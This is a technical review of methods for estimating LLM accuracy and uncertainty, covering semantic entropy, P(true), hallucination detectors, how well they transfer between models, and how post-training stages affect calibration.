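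Semantic entropy was less steady across the older models in Agnimo and colleagues' tests. On PreciseWikiQA, it had an AUROC of 0.74 for Mistral 7B, 0.71 for Llama-2 7B and 0.59 for Llama-2 13B, a wider spread than for sequence probability. On RAGTruth, its AUROC was below 0.5 for all three models and 0.32 for Mistral. The method may be a poor match for that task because a model that adds the same true but unsupported fact to every sample has low semantic entropy, but the annotators still mark an error.

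In a broader test, Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text, using four models and four dataset settings that covered both open-ended and fixed-option questions. No method was consistently best. Methods that compare candidate answers with one another generally did well, and those that used a known list of options had a clearer advantage when the question came with one. This fits the clinical result, since grouping answers by option letter is much easier than deciding whether two paragraphs mean the same thing. Methods that combined several signals also did well under most conditions.

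### Twelve models that read images

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*. They used 12 open-weight models that take images as well as text. The models came from two generations each of the InternVL and Qwen-VL families and had from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They answered questions from five benchmarks about images, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference. The researchers compared 12 ways of scoring uncertainty that require no training.

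Averaged over the models, the methods' AUROCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.74. The models' averages varied less, from 0.67 to 0.75. Seifi and colleagues conclude that how well a score ranks answers depends mainly on the method, and that the model has a limited effect.

The two ranges are not directly comparable, however. The first covers all 12 methods, including several weak ones. Some of these read token entropy from answers generated at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature is the number by which the software divides the logits before applying the softmax, and a value this low pushes nearly all the probability onto one token, which leaves little entropy to measure. The second range averages only three methods, the best of each type:

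- the maximum token entropy from an extra response generated at temperature 1;
- P(true), for which one shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probability of "true";
- kernel language entropy (KLE), a variant of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity between ten sampled answers instead of sorting them into separate groups.

These three methods have average AUROCs of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.74, a range about as wide as the range across models. Once an operator has ruled out the weak methods, the model affects AUROC about as much as the method does.

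### What averages leave out

Even a fair comparison of averages can hide how much the best score depends on the model. Suppose that score X has an AUROC of 0.8 on model A and 0.6 on model B, while score Y has 0.6 on A and 0.8 on B. Both scores average 0.7, and so do both models, but using the wrong score for a model lowers the AUROC by 0.2. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one choice depends on the other.

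Two of Seifi and colleagues' models come close to this pattern:

| AUROC | Maximum entropy | P(true) | KLE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The averages are almost equal, but KLE is much better than P(true) for the first model and clearly worse for the second.

An analysis of variance shows how common such reversals are across all 12 models. Seifi and colleagues do not report one, but it can be calculated from the 36 AUROCs they publish for these three methods. Differences between the methods' averages account for 40% of the variation in AUROC, and differences between the models' averages for 28%. The remaining 32% is interaction, meaning that a method did better or worse on a particular model than the two averages would predict. Little of this interaction is due to chance, because the standard deviation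 across repeated runs was at most 0.01. Counting the interaction, the model is therefore involved in about 60% of the variation, although its average effect is smaller than the method's.

Some of the interaction between method and model is related to model size. The average AUROC of P(true) rose from 0.66 for the 2-billion-parameter models to 0.71 for those with 7 or 8 billion and 0.75 for the largest, while the averages for KLE and maximum entropy hardly changed. Larger models seem to be better at judging their own answers, whereas disagreement among samples is about as informative in a small model as in a large one. An operator could use this pattern to make a first guess about an untested model, but models of the same size can differ. P(true) had an AUROC of 0.71 for InternVL3.5-2B and 0.61 for its predecessor of the same size.

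### Coverage depends more on the model

The results differ when the researchers measure coverage at a fixed risk. A system can answer the questions where its responses are least uncertain and decline the rest. Its coverage at 20% risk is the largest share of questions it can answer while getting at most 20% of those answers wrong. In this study, coverage ranged from 0.20 to 0.61 across models and from 0.17 to 0.46 across methods. Among the three best methods, it ranged only from 0.36 to 0.46, so the model clearly matters more in that comparison.

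Accuracy accounts for much of this. A perfect score would put every right answer ahead of every wrong one. The system could then answer all the questions it gets right, plus as many wrong ones as the risk limit allows. With accuracy a and risk limit r, this gives

maximum coverage = a / (1 − r)

At 20% risk, meaning that 20% of the answers given are wrong, a model that is right half the time can reach a coverage (the share of questions it answers) of at most 62.5%, and one that is right 70% of the time can reach 87.5%. The 12 models' accuracies ranged from 48.0% to 70.7%. InternVL2-8B and InternVL3.5-38B had nearly the same average AUROC, 0.72 and 0.71, but the first had a coverage of 0.36 and the second 0.61.

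Coverage is a poor measure of whether an estimator suits a model, because it depends on the quality of the answers as well as the quality of the score. A more accurate model gets higher coverage from an equally informative score. The AUROC and coverage results don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. An operator choosing a model to automate a task should care about coverage, while one who has already chosen the model needs to know which score works on it.

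### Answer length as the task difference

Tasks can differ in many ways at once, including subject, difficulty and format. Seifi and colleagues isolated one of these differences by asking the models the same 218 image questions twice, once requesting only the final answer and once requesting a detailed one. Accuracy barely changed, from 55.4% to 54.6%, but the scores changed a great deal.

| AUROC on the same questions | Short answers | Long answers |
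|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| P(true) | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| KLE | 0.81 | 0.75 |

A short answer has only a few tokens, so uncertainty about one of them probably matters. A long answer has many places where the model could have chosen another word without changing the claim. P(true) moved in the opposite direction, perhaps because a full answer gives the model more to judge.

Format made much less difference. Removing the options from two multiple-choice benchmarks lowered accuracy from 65% to 36%, yet the leading methods, maximum entropy, semantic entropy and KLE, stayed within 0.03 of one another. A change in length, by contrast, reversed the order of maximum entropy and P(true) with no real drop in accuracy.

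This result helps explain why Agnimo and colleagues' rankings changed so much between tasks, since those tasks require answers ranging from a few words to several paragraphs. Models can also write answers of different lengths to the same prompt, so part of what looks like a difference between models may be a difference in how much they write. An operator can at least measure length without grading the answers.

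### How far model differences are secondary

There is a good case for treating the model as a secondary concern. In Agnimo and colleagues' study, changing the task changed the ranking of scores far more than changing the model did. In the multimodal study, KLE had the highest or joint-highest AUROC of the three leading methods on 11 of the 12 models. Using KLE for every model would have lost nothing on those 11 and 0.07 in AUROC on Qwen3-VL-32B.

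Seifi and colleagues built a rule that is the same for every model. It uses maximum entropy for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. It matched KLE's average AUROC of 0.74 with two passes through the model per question instead of KLE's 11. When they added a third pass that let the model reply "unknown" and treated those replies as uncertain, the average rose to 0.79. On this evidence, an operator who knows how long the answers are can choose a reasonable score before testing anything on the target model.

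Building an accuracy estimator takes more than choosing a score. Even this rule relied on thresholds that the researchers fitted separately for each model. They also fitted a curve for each combination of model and method to turn scores into error probabilities, using up to 60 questions from each benchmark. They then applied each curve to the benchmarks one at a time. Every method they tested this way had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13, no better than predicting the same overall error rate for every answer. Methods that ranked answers well were about as miscalibrated as those that ranked them badly.

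Seifi and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in accuracy between benchmarks. The link between score and correctness changes from one benchmark to another, so one curve per model could not fit benchmarks as different as multiple-choice science questions and long descriptions of images. The error in a benchmark's estimated accuracy can be smaller than its ECE, because overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out, but the study does not report that error. A better AUROC is therefore only weak evidence that the accuracy estimate will be better.

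The case for treating the model as secondary thus applies to choosing which score to try first, not to how accurate the resulting estimate will be. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's correlations ranged from 0.91 down to −0.22 with a single method, which suggests that accuracy may differ widely between models. A score that does well on average can also be a poor choice for a particular model. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the default choice of KLE would have taken 11 passes per question and given a coverage of 45%, while P(true) took two passes and gave 61%.

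## Applying an estimator trained on one model to another

An operator who switches to a new model can grade some of its answers and refit the accuracy estimator, or keep the old estimator and avoid the grading. Refitting works if the procedure suits many models. The old estimator works without refitting only if the relationship it learned between signals and correctness also holds for the new model, which supplied none of its training data. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro refitted their estimator for each of their nine models, so their results don't show whether an estimator trained on one model would work on another.

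Most experiments that apply an estimator trained on one model to another use hallucination detectors, classifiers that give each answer a probability of being false or unsupported. Subtracting that probability from 1 and averaging over a slice would give an accuracy estimate, but researchers rarely do this. They usually report only how well the detector separates good answers from bad ones.

### A detector refitted for eight models and moved between two

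In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) built a detector that treats logprobs as a time series. For each token, it receives the logprobs of the chosen token and the 19 most likely alternatives, plus five numbers calculated from them, such as entropy and the chosen token's rank. A network of about 5 million parameters processes this sequence forwards and backwards, averages its internal state over the 15% of tokens where that state is largest, and outputs one probability of hallucination. Because the network uses the order of the tokens, it can distinguish a burst of uncertainty around a name from mild uncertainty throughout, even if the mean entropy is the same.

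Shapiro and colleagues measure performance with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged responses that really are hallucinated, with recall, the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50% has an F1 of 0.62. Shapiro and colleagues average the F1 for hallucinated responses and the F1 for faithful ones. On their test set, guessing labels at random in proportion to how common each label is scores 0.507. Giving every response the same label scores 0.327, because F1 is then zero for one of the two classes.

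The researchers trained a separate detector for each of eight models with 360 million to 70 billion parameters. The scores ranged from 0.59 for the smallest model to 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.66. Some of this spread comes from tuning, because they chose the network's settings for Llama 3.1 8B. A brief retuning for Qwen 2.5 7B raised that model's score by 0.03. The procedure therefore seems to suit models of very different sizes.

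The fitted detectors did much worse when Shapiro and colleagues moved them between models without refitting:

| F1 | Llama 3.1 8B logprobs | Qwen 2.5 7B logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on Llama | 0.670 | 0.540 |
| Detector trained on Qwen | 0.51 | 0.627 |
| Weighted random guessing | 0.507 | 0.507 |

The Llama detector kept about a fifth of its advantage over guessing, and the Qwen detector kept almost none.

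F1 depends on the threshold above which the detector flags a response, so a detector can have a low F1 and still rank responses well. If the new model's entropy is higher throughout, the detector may flag far too many responses while still giving the worst ones the highest scores. *HALMES* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that take images. Moving its detectors between two model families lowered AUROC from above 0.90 to 0.80 in one direction and 0.86 in the other, but the moved detectors flagged about a third of the normal segments. Shapiro and colleagues report only F1 for their transfers, so their detectors may have ranked responses better than the table suggests.

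### What scoring existing text can show

In most of these tests, Shapiro and colleagues used labeled responses that the target model had not written. They ran each response through the target model and recorded the probabilities it gave to the words, a technique called teacher forcing.

The Llama and Qwen detectors used the same texts and labels, so the drop in performance after transfer can't be due to the two models making different mistakes or writing answers of different lengths. The two models gave different probabilities to the same words, and a detector trained on one model's probabilities did not work on the other's.

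But teacher forcing doesn't test whether a model's uncertainty can be used to detect its own errors. The target model may assign a low probability to a false date that another model wrote, but when it writes a false date itself, that date is often its most likely continuation. The test didn't include the eight models' own answers, so the steady scores across them are weak evidence of how well one could estimate their accuracy. This may be why the scores vary so much less than Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's correlations.

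Shapiro and colleagues tested the detector on answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote itself. Its AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, but 0.65 on the conversational questions of CoQA and 0.59 on news summaries. They did not repeat the transfer test on model-written answers.

Teacher forcing also makes refitting look like less work than it would be for an operator. Shapiro and colleagues say that fitting a new detector takes minutes on a single graphics processor, because they can run the same 60,000 labeled responses through any model. An operator who wants to know how often a new model's own answers are right has to grade some of those answers.

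### Adding the identities of the candidate tokens

In *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) tested transfer on answers that the target models wrote themselves. Their detector, LOS-Net, is a network of about a million parameters that receives, at each step, the highest token probabilities in descending order and the probability and rank of the chosen token. When they applied it to a different model without refitting, its scores were somewhat predictive but did not beat simple scores such as the mean token probability.

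LOS-Net did much better after a short round of further training on the new model's graded answers. It then beat the best simple score in 15 of 18 cases, and it beat an identical network trained from scratch for the same short time in 16 of the 18. Some of what the detector had learned therefore carried over to the new model, but not enough for it to work without further training. Although that training took less than a minute, it still required graded answers from the new model.

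Sorting the probabilities lets one network handle models with different vocabularies, but it discards which token each probability belongs to. In *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) point out that LOS-Net therefore receives the same numbers whether a model splits its probability between "big" and "small" or between "big" and "huge". The model is uncertain about a fact in the first case, but only about the wording in the second.

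Their detector, GURI, adds the missing identities in three steps:

- It splits the text of each candidate token with one shared tokenizer, so that a given word is represented in the same way whichever model proposed it.
- It gives each piece a fixed list of random numbers as an identifier, and averages the identifiers of a candidate's pieces.
- A small network merges each candidate's identifier and logprob into one value, and a network like LOS-Net processes the resulting sequence.

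The identifiers carry no information about meaning, so GURI has to learn from graded answers which candidates tend to accompany errors. Replacing the identifiers with embeddings from a trained language model, which reflect meaning, did not improve the results. Most of the benefit came from the identities of the candidates the model did not choose. GURI did just as well without the identity of the chosen token, but worse when it received only that identity.

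Goldshtein and colleagues tested transfer between Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3 8B. The models answered questions from HotpotQA and TriviaQA without supporting text, and from Natural Questions with a passage. Transferring in both directions between each pair of models gave 18 transfers across the three datasets. Without refitting, GURI had a higher AUROC than the transferred LOS-Net in 17 of them. GURI also beat the new model's own simple confidence score in 17, while LOS-Net did so in only 7.

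That confidence score is a fairly strong baseline, because the researchers used graded answers from the new model to choose the best of several versions. A LOS-Net trained on the new model is an even stronger baseline, and the transferred GURI beat it in only five cases. An operator who can grade the new model's answers would therefore usually do better to train a detector on them, even the weaker one.

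GURI did worse than the confidence score in only one transfer, from Ministral to Llama on HotpotQA, where its AUROC was 0.50. The reverse transfer gave 0.69, and the same pair of models gave 0.73 on TriviaQA. Goldshtein and colleagues confirmed that the token identifiers had loaded correctly but found no explanation. An operator without grades for the new model would have had no obvious warning of this failure.

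### Changing the model and the questions together

When the model changes, the kinds of questions often change too. Goldshtein and colleagues published the scores for every combination of model and dataset, so one can compare how much AUROC drops when each changes. The table gives average AUROCs for HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the two datasets without supporting passages.

| What changed after training | Simple confidence | LOS-Net | GURI |
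|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Model | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dataset | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Model and dataset | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

GURI's performance drops by 0.12 when the model changes and by 0.09 when the dataset changes. When both change, it drops by 0.20, nearly the sum of the two, which leaves GURI no better on average than the simple score. With both changed, individual results ranged from 0.43 to 0.73.

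Transfers to or from Natural Questions, where the models had a passage to consult, failed almost completely. GURI's AUROC averaged 0.53 when the model stayed the same and 0.51 when it changed, compared with 0.59 for simple confidence. Keeping the same model therefore didn't prevent failure when the task changed greatly. GURI may be especially sensitive to such changes because the words that accompany errors in one set of questions may not accompany them in another.

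The grading also counted an answer as correct if the reference text appeared anywhere in it, even inside another word. The open-weight models kept generating until they reached 100 tokens, even after signaling the end of their answer, and a match in that extra text counted too. Some of what the detectors learned may therefore concern these side effects rather than factual errors.

### Moving a classifier or keeping the model it reads

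Results for detectors that use internal activations appear to conflict. In a pilot study reported in *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained three standard detectors on activations from each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B) answering questions from seven benchmarks. Every detector performed well on the model it was trained on and close to chance on the other two.

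In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) found that their detectors did work across models, even models from different families. Their test differed from that of Deng and colleagues, who applied a classifier trained on one model's activations to another model's activations. Mrykhin and Malykh always read activations from the model used in training and changed only which model had written the answers.

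Suppose a classifier is trained on Qwen's activations and then applied to Llama's answers. In the CHORD pilot, the classifier would receive Llama's activations as Llama generates an answer. In Mrykhin and Malykh's experiment, Qwen would process the text of Llama's answer, and the classifier would receive Qwen's activations.

The coordinates of an activation vector have no shared meaning across models. If someone reordered a model's internal coordinates and adjusted its weights to match, the model would write exactly the same text, but a classifier that had learned to use coordinate 1,200 would receive an unrelated number. Separately trained models differ far more than this, so having vectors of the same length isn't enough for a classifier to transfer between the three models in the pilot.

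A further comparison by Deng and colleagues supports this explanation. When they kept the model fixed and tested on a new benchmark, standard detectors had average AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.68. When they tested on a new model family, the averages were 0.50 to 0.52. The detectors could evidently learn signs of error that carried over to new questions, but they could not find those signs in another model's activations. (The training data also differed between the two tests, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

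Mrykhin and Malykh had Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 12B answer TriviaQA questions. Each detector generally did best on answers from its own model. But for each model's answers, the best detector was usually the one built on Qwen3 32B, the largest model. The size of the detector's model therefore seems to matter more than whether that model generated the answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports similar results for five models, with AUROCs on other models' text typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on text from the detector's own model.

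Detectors of this kind are closer to trained graders than to measures of the target model's uncertainty. They need only the target's text, so an operator can use them when the provider hides logprobs, but has to run a second model on every answer. Their performance also still depends on the type of question. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained a detector on two datasets and tested it on a third, its AUROC was 0.63 when the third dataset was trivia, 0.53 when it was medical questions and 0.52 when it was mathematics.

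Deng and colleagues also found a way to transfer a classifier from one model's activations to another's. Their full method, CHORD, describes how a model's activations relate to one another across layers, tokens and blocks of coordinates. These relations are easier to compare across models than the coordinates are. During training, the method repeatedly sets aside one of the source models and favors changes to the classifier that also help on that model.

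The researchers tested CHORD on eight models from three families, each time training it only on models from the other two families. Its average AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the best method that needs no training, and it came first on all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Without the network component that processes the relations, the average fell to 0.71, and without the special training it fell to 0.73. CHORD therefore needed both to clearly outperform the best method that needs no training.

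### Correctness predictors trained on many models' answers

If a detector fails because it has learned the habits of one model, training it on several models should help. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on graded answers from eight models to MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The predictor receives a question, the name of the model that answered and its full response. It is asked whether the response is correct, and the probability it gives to "yes" is the confidence score.

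Xiao and colleagues applied it to two models whose answers had not been part of its training, and compared it with predictors trained on those models' own answers:

| Source of the score | Phi-3-mini: AUROC | Phi-3-mini: ECE | Qwen3 32B: AUROC | Qwen3 32B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target model's own P(true) | 0.64 | 0.042 | 0.86 | 0.074 |
| Predictor trained on the target | 0.85 | 0.026 | 0.88 | 0.022 |
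| Predictor trained on eight other models | 0.88 | 0.017 | 0.88 | 0.029 |

These figures include calibration, so they say something about accuracy estimates. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE, so the predictor's estimate of overall accuracy was off by at most 1.7 points for Phi-3-mini and 2.9 points for Qwen3 32B, without a single grade from either model. (Estimates for individual subjects within MMLU could be further off.)

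The predictor did less well when the questions changed. On TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA answers (both had an AUROC of 0.90), but its scores were less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.105 instead of 0.023). Xiao and colleagues then fitted a correction curve to 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, which reduced the ECE to 0.031.

The predictor uses the text of the answer and not the target's probabilities, so this success doesn't show that the link between a model's logprobs and its accuracy carries over. Much of the predictor's ability seems to come from knowledge of the subject. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were right. When they withheld the answers, which made knowledge of the subject less useful, the two models did about equally well. Such a predictor may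 therefore do poorly when the target model has much more knowledge. Mrykhin and Malykh saw signs of this, since their smaller detectors generally did worse on answers by stronger models.

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) also had success training on several models, in this case to detect errors in individual tokens. When the detector was trained on five models and tested on a sixth, its average AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.84 when the training data included the tested model. The lowest AUROC was 0.78, when GPT-4 was left out of training. Training on one dataset and testing on another again gave worse results, with an AUROC of 0.74 in one direction and 0.63 in the other.

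### Rescaling the signals for each model

Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to put each model's signals on a common scale. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 31 features of answers by Mistral 7B, including semantic entropy and statistics of token entropy. The averages of 7 of these features differed by more than a factor of three between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the seven required access to the model's probabilities or internals.

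They propose collecting 50 to 100 ungraded examples from each new model and standardizing every feature x with that model's own mean μ and standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose mean token entropy averages 0.6 for model A, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.2 for model B, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An answer with an entropy of 0.4 is unusually certain for A (z = −1) but unusually uncertain for B (z = 2). A detector trained on A's raw entropies would treat B's answer as safe. Rescaling would correct this. Bera and colleagues expect rescaling to recover most of the performance lost in transfer, but they have not tested it.

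Even if rescaling restores the ranking, it can remove information needed to estimate accuracy. Suppose the estimator fitted on model A gives each answer a probability of 0.60 − 0.10z of being correct. For any new model, z averages zero over the examples used for rescaling, so the estimated accuracy on those examples is always 60%. If model B has low entropy because it is right 85% of the time, the estimate is 25 points too low. BEACON's classifier is not linear, so its estimated accuracy would not be fixed at one value, but rescaling would still hide a real difference between the models. The method is better suited to ranking one model's answers or slices than to estimating a new model's accuracy.

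### Can better signals fix transfer?

One view is that an estimator is tied to the model it was trained on. Shapiro and colleagues suppose, only as an intuition that guided their design, that each model converts the true probability of a token into its own probability through a different function. If one model inflates a true probability of 0.7 to 0.9 and another reports it correctly, a curve fitted to the first will give wrong estimates for the second. The transfer test by Shapiro and colleagues is the best evidence for this view, because the texts and labels were identical and only the probabilities changed. Even GURI, which transfers much better than LOS-Net, lost 0.12 in AUROC on HotpotQA and TriviaQA when the model changed.

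The opposing view is that transfer fails because of how the detector represents its input. The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the representation without using any grades from the new model. One detector usually did worse than simple confidence, but nearly always did better after token identities were added to its input. In Deng and colleagues' tests, standard detectors were close to chance on new model families, while CHORD reached 0.80 with training data from the same source models. Changing the representation could not have produced these improvements if the link between signals and errors were wholly specific to each model.

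The evidence on ranking answers better supports the second view. The near-random results come mainly from detectors whose inputs are not comparable across models, and the results improve when the inputs are made comparable. But the successful methods all need more than the usual logprob statistics. GURI needs the text of the alternatives, CHORD needs activations, and the others need a second model to process every answer. None of these experiments shows that a classifier fitted to summary statistics of one model's token entropy still works on a new model.

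Estimating a model's accuracy is harder than distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones, because an estimator can distinguish them well and still give the wrong accuracy figure. Of the experiments described here, only Xiao and colleagues' measures calibration on models outside the training data, and it covers two models answering familiar kinds of questions.

Goldshtein and colleagues' models would have been a poor test of accuracy estimates because their accuracies were similar on each dataset, ranging from 25% to 30% on HotpotQA, 59% to 61% on TriviaQA and 55% to 63% on Natural Questions. An operator who assumed that a new model was as accurate as the old one would have been off by at most about 8 points. Testing whether a transferred estimator can recognize a much better or much worse model would require models whose accuracies differ widely.

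## Training and serving differences that change the signal

Two models' signals can differ because developers trained them on different data, with different rewards or at different sizes, or because operators run them with different settings. Comparing two finished models doesn't show which of these factors is responsible, because they all vary at once. Researchers get better evidence by changing one factor at a time, for example by testing the same model before and after one stage of its training.

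If a model becomes equally overconfident on every slice, refitting the estimator corrects for it, so a change in the raw probabilities does more harm when it affects slices differently. Most studies of these factors measure raw calibration or AUROC without fitting an estimator, so they provide only indirect evidence about accuracy estimates.

### Why next-token training rewards calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant.

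Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model cannot tell the questions in some group apart, and the answer is A for 60% of them and B for 40%. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7, its average loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

Lowering that probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673, the lowest possible value. The loss therefore pushes the model's confidence toward its actual rate of correct answers.

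Rewarding a model for correct answers does not train it to match its probabilities to how often each answer is right. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right the other 40%, and the model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.52, while always choosing A gets 0.60. Training for this reward therefore favors giving A a probability of 100%.

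The argument from the loss applies to single tokens, but a model can word the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample 50 answers per question and group them by meaning, as is done to compute semantic entropy, but they treat the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If a model is semantically calibrated, then among questions where this share is 70%, for example, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

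They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence alone would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds every such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn, which is plausible but unproven. An adjustment should be easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token, even if it can't predict which answer is correct.

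Nakkiran and colleagues tested these ideas in more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Base models also became miscalibrated when they worked through mathematics problems step by step.

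The base models were calibrated on each dataset separately, so the relationship between confidence and accuracy stayed roughly the same across datasets. For the instruction-tuned models, it varied. When they reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but overconfident on a harder set. A curve for estimating accuracy from confidence that corrected the underconfidence would therefore make the overconfidence worse.

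The theory also suggests a way to predict calibration without grading answers. Nakkiran and colleagues fine-tuned small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models so that each model would immediately give the final answer it would normally reach. Models whose add-ons reproduced their distribution of answers more closely were generally better calibrated. This check requires access to the model's weights, and the theory gives no reason to expect it to work after reinforcement learning. Even for base models, the questions must resemble the training text, so the researchers would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

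### What each stage of post-training does

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on example responses with the same loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning favors responses that earn a reward, which may come from a model of human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check of the answer, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

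If the loss keeps a model calibrated, SFT should harm calibration less than the later stages do. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with SFT, and one with both SFT and DPO. The version with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The comparison isolates the DPO stage well, but it covers only versions of one base model.

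*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) traces open models through all these stages and finds that the probabilities for the first token became more concentrated at each one. Longer responses can't explain this change. In the final version of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, after RLVR, confident errors reached 3.83%, which was 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% above the rate after DPO. This increase alone doesn't show that confidence has become less informative, because the rate of confident errors can also rise when a model becomes more confident about everything, including its correct answers.

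GPT-4 is the best-known early case of post-training affecting calibration. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), RLHF barely changed its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, from 73.7% to 74.0%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites that report as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4's ECE before RLHF as 0.7 on part of the MMLU benchmark. This must mean 0.7%, because the paper calls it much lower than the ECE of any model it tested.

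Developers have since stopped publishing such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3. An operator therefore can't look up what post-training did to a current model's probabilities.

Rewarding correct answers does not always change calibration much. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model on HotpotQA questions. They derived each model's confidence from its semantic entropy and averaged the expected calibration error (ECE) over four sets of questions. After training, the average ECE went from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral. The starting models may already have been instruction-tuned, in which case that earlier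 training could have caused most of the miscalibration.

Llama's average change is small because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. On HotpotQA, its ECE fell from 0.295 to 0.257 as its accuracy rose from 19% to 31%. On Natural Questions, its ECE rose from 0.119 to 0.169 while its accuracy stayed at 45%. An operator who kept using a curve fitted before this training could therefore get a different error on each dataset.

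Reinforcement learning can improve calibration if the reward encourages it. When Yu and colleagues added a second reward that favors agreement among correct answers and disagreement among wrong ones, the three models' average ECEs fell to between 0.108 and 0.130.

### Does post-training improve the signal?

In a study of 80 models, Tao and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. They report that post-training consistently improved both calibration and discrimination, which seems to contradict the findings above, but their results for individual models only partly support that conclusion. The table averages the results for the six sizes they tested in both versions.

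| Source of confidence | Base ECE | Post-trained ECE | Base AUROC | Post-trained AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Stated number | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Hedging words | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When confidence came from token probabilities, the base version had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the post-trained version in all six pairs. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.418 after post-training. This agrees with the finding that post-training can harm calibration. But when the models stated their confidence as a number, calibration was better after post-training in every pair, perhaps because post-training teaches models to follow instructions, including instructions to state their confidence.

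The two studies also measure different things. Nakkiran and colleagues measure how often repeated answers agree in meaning. Tao and colleagues' token-probability score is 1 divided by the perplexity, which equals the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response. If a response has 99 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each and an answer letter with a probability of 0.99, the score is 0.90. Lowering the letter's probability to 0.5 only reduces the score to 0.89. Even if the next-token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, there is no reason to expect this average to match the share of correct answers.

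Tao and colleagues also prompted for a short step-by-step explanation before the answer. The theory doesn't predict that base models will be calibrated in that setting, so a high ECE there is not evidence against the theory.

The comparison is also uneven because Tao and colleagues discarded responses that did not follow the required format. This removed 17% of responses on average, and up to 5,000 of about 12,000 for the smallest Qwen3 model. If the base models broke the format more often, the two versions were graded on different questions.

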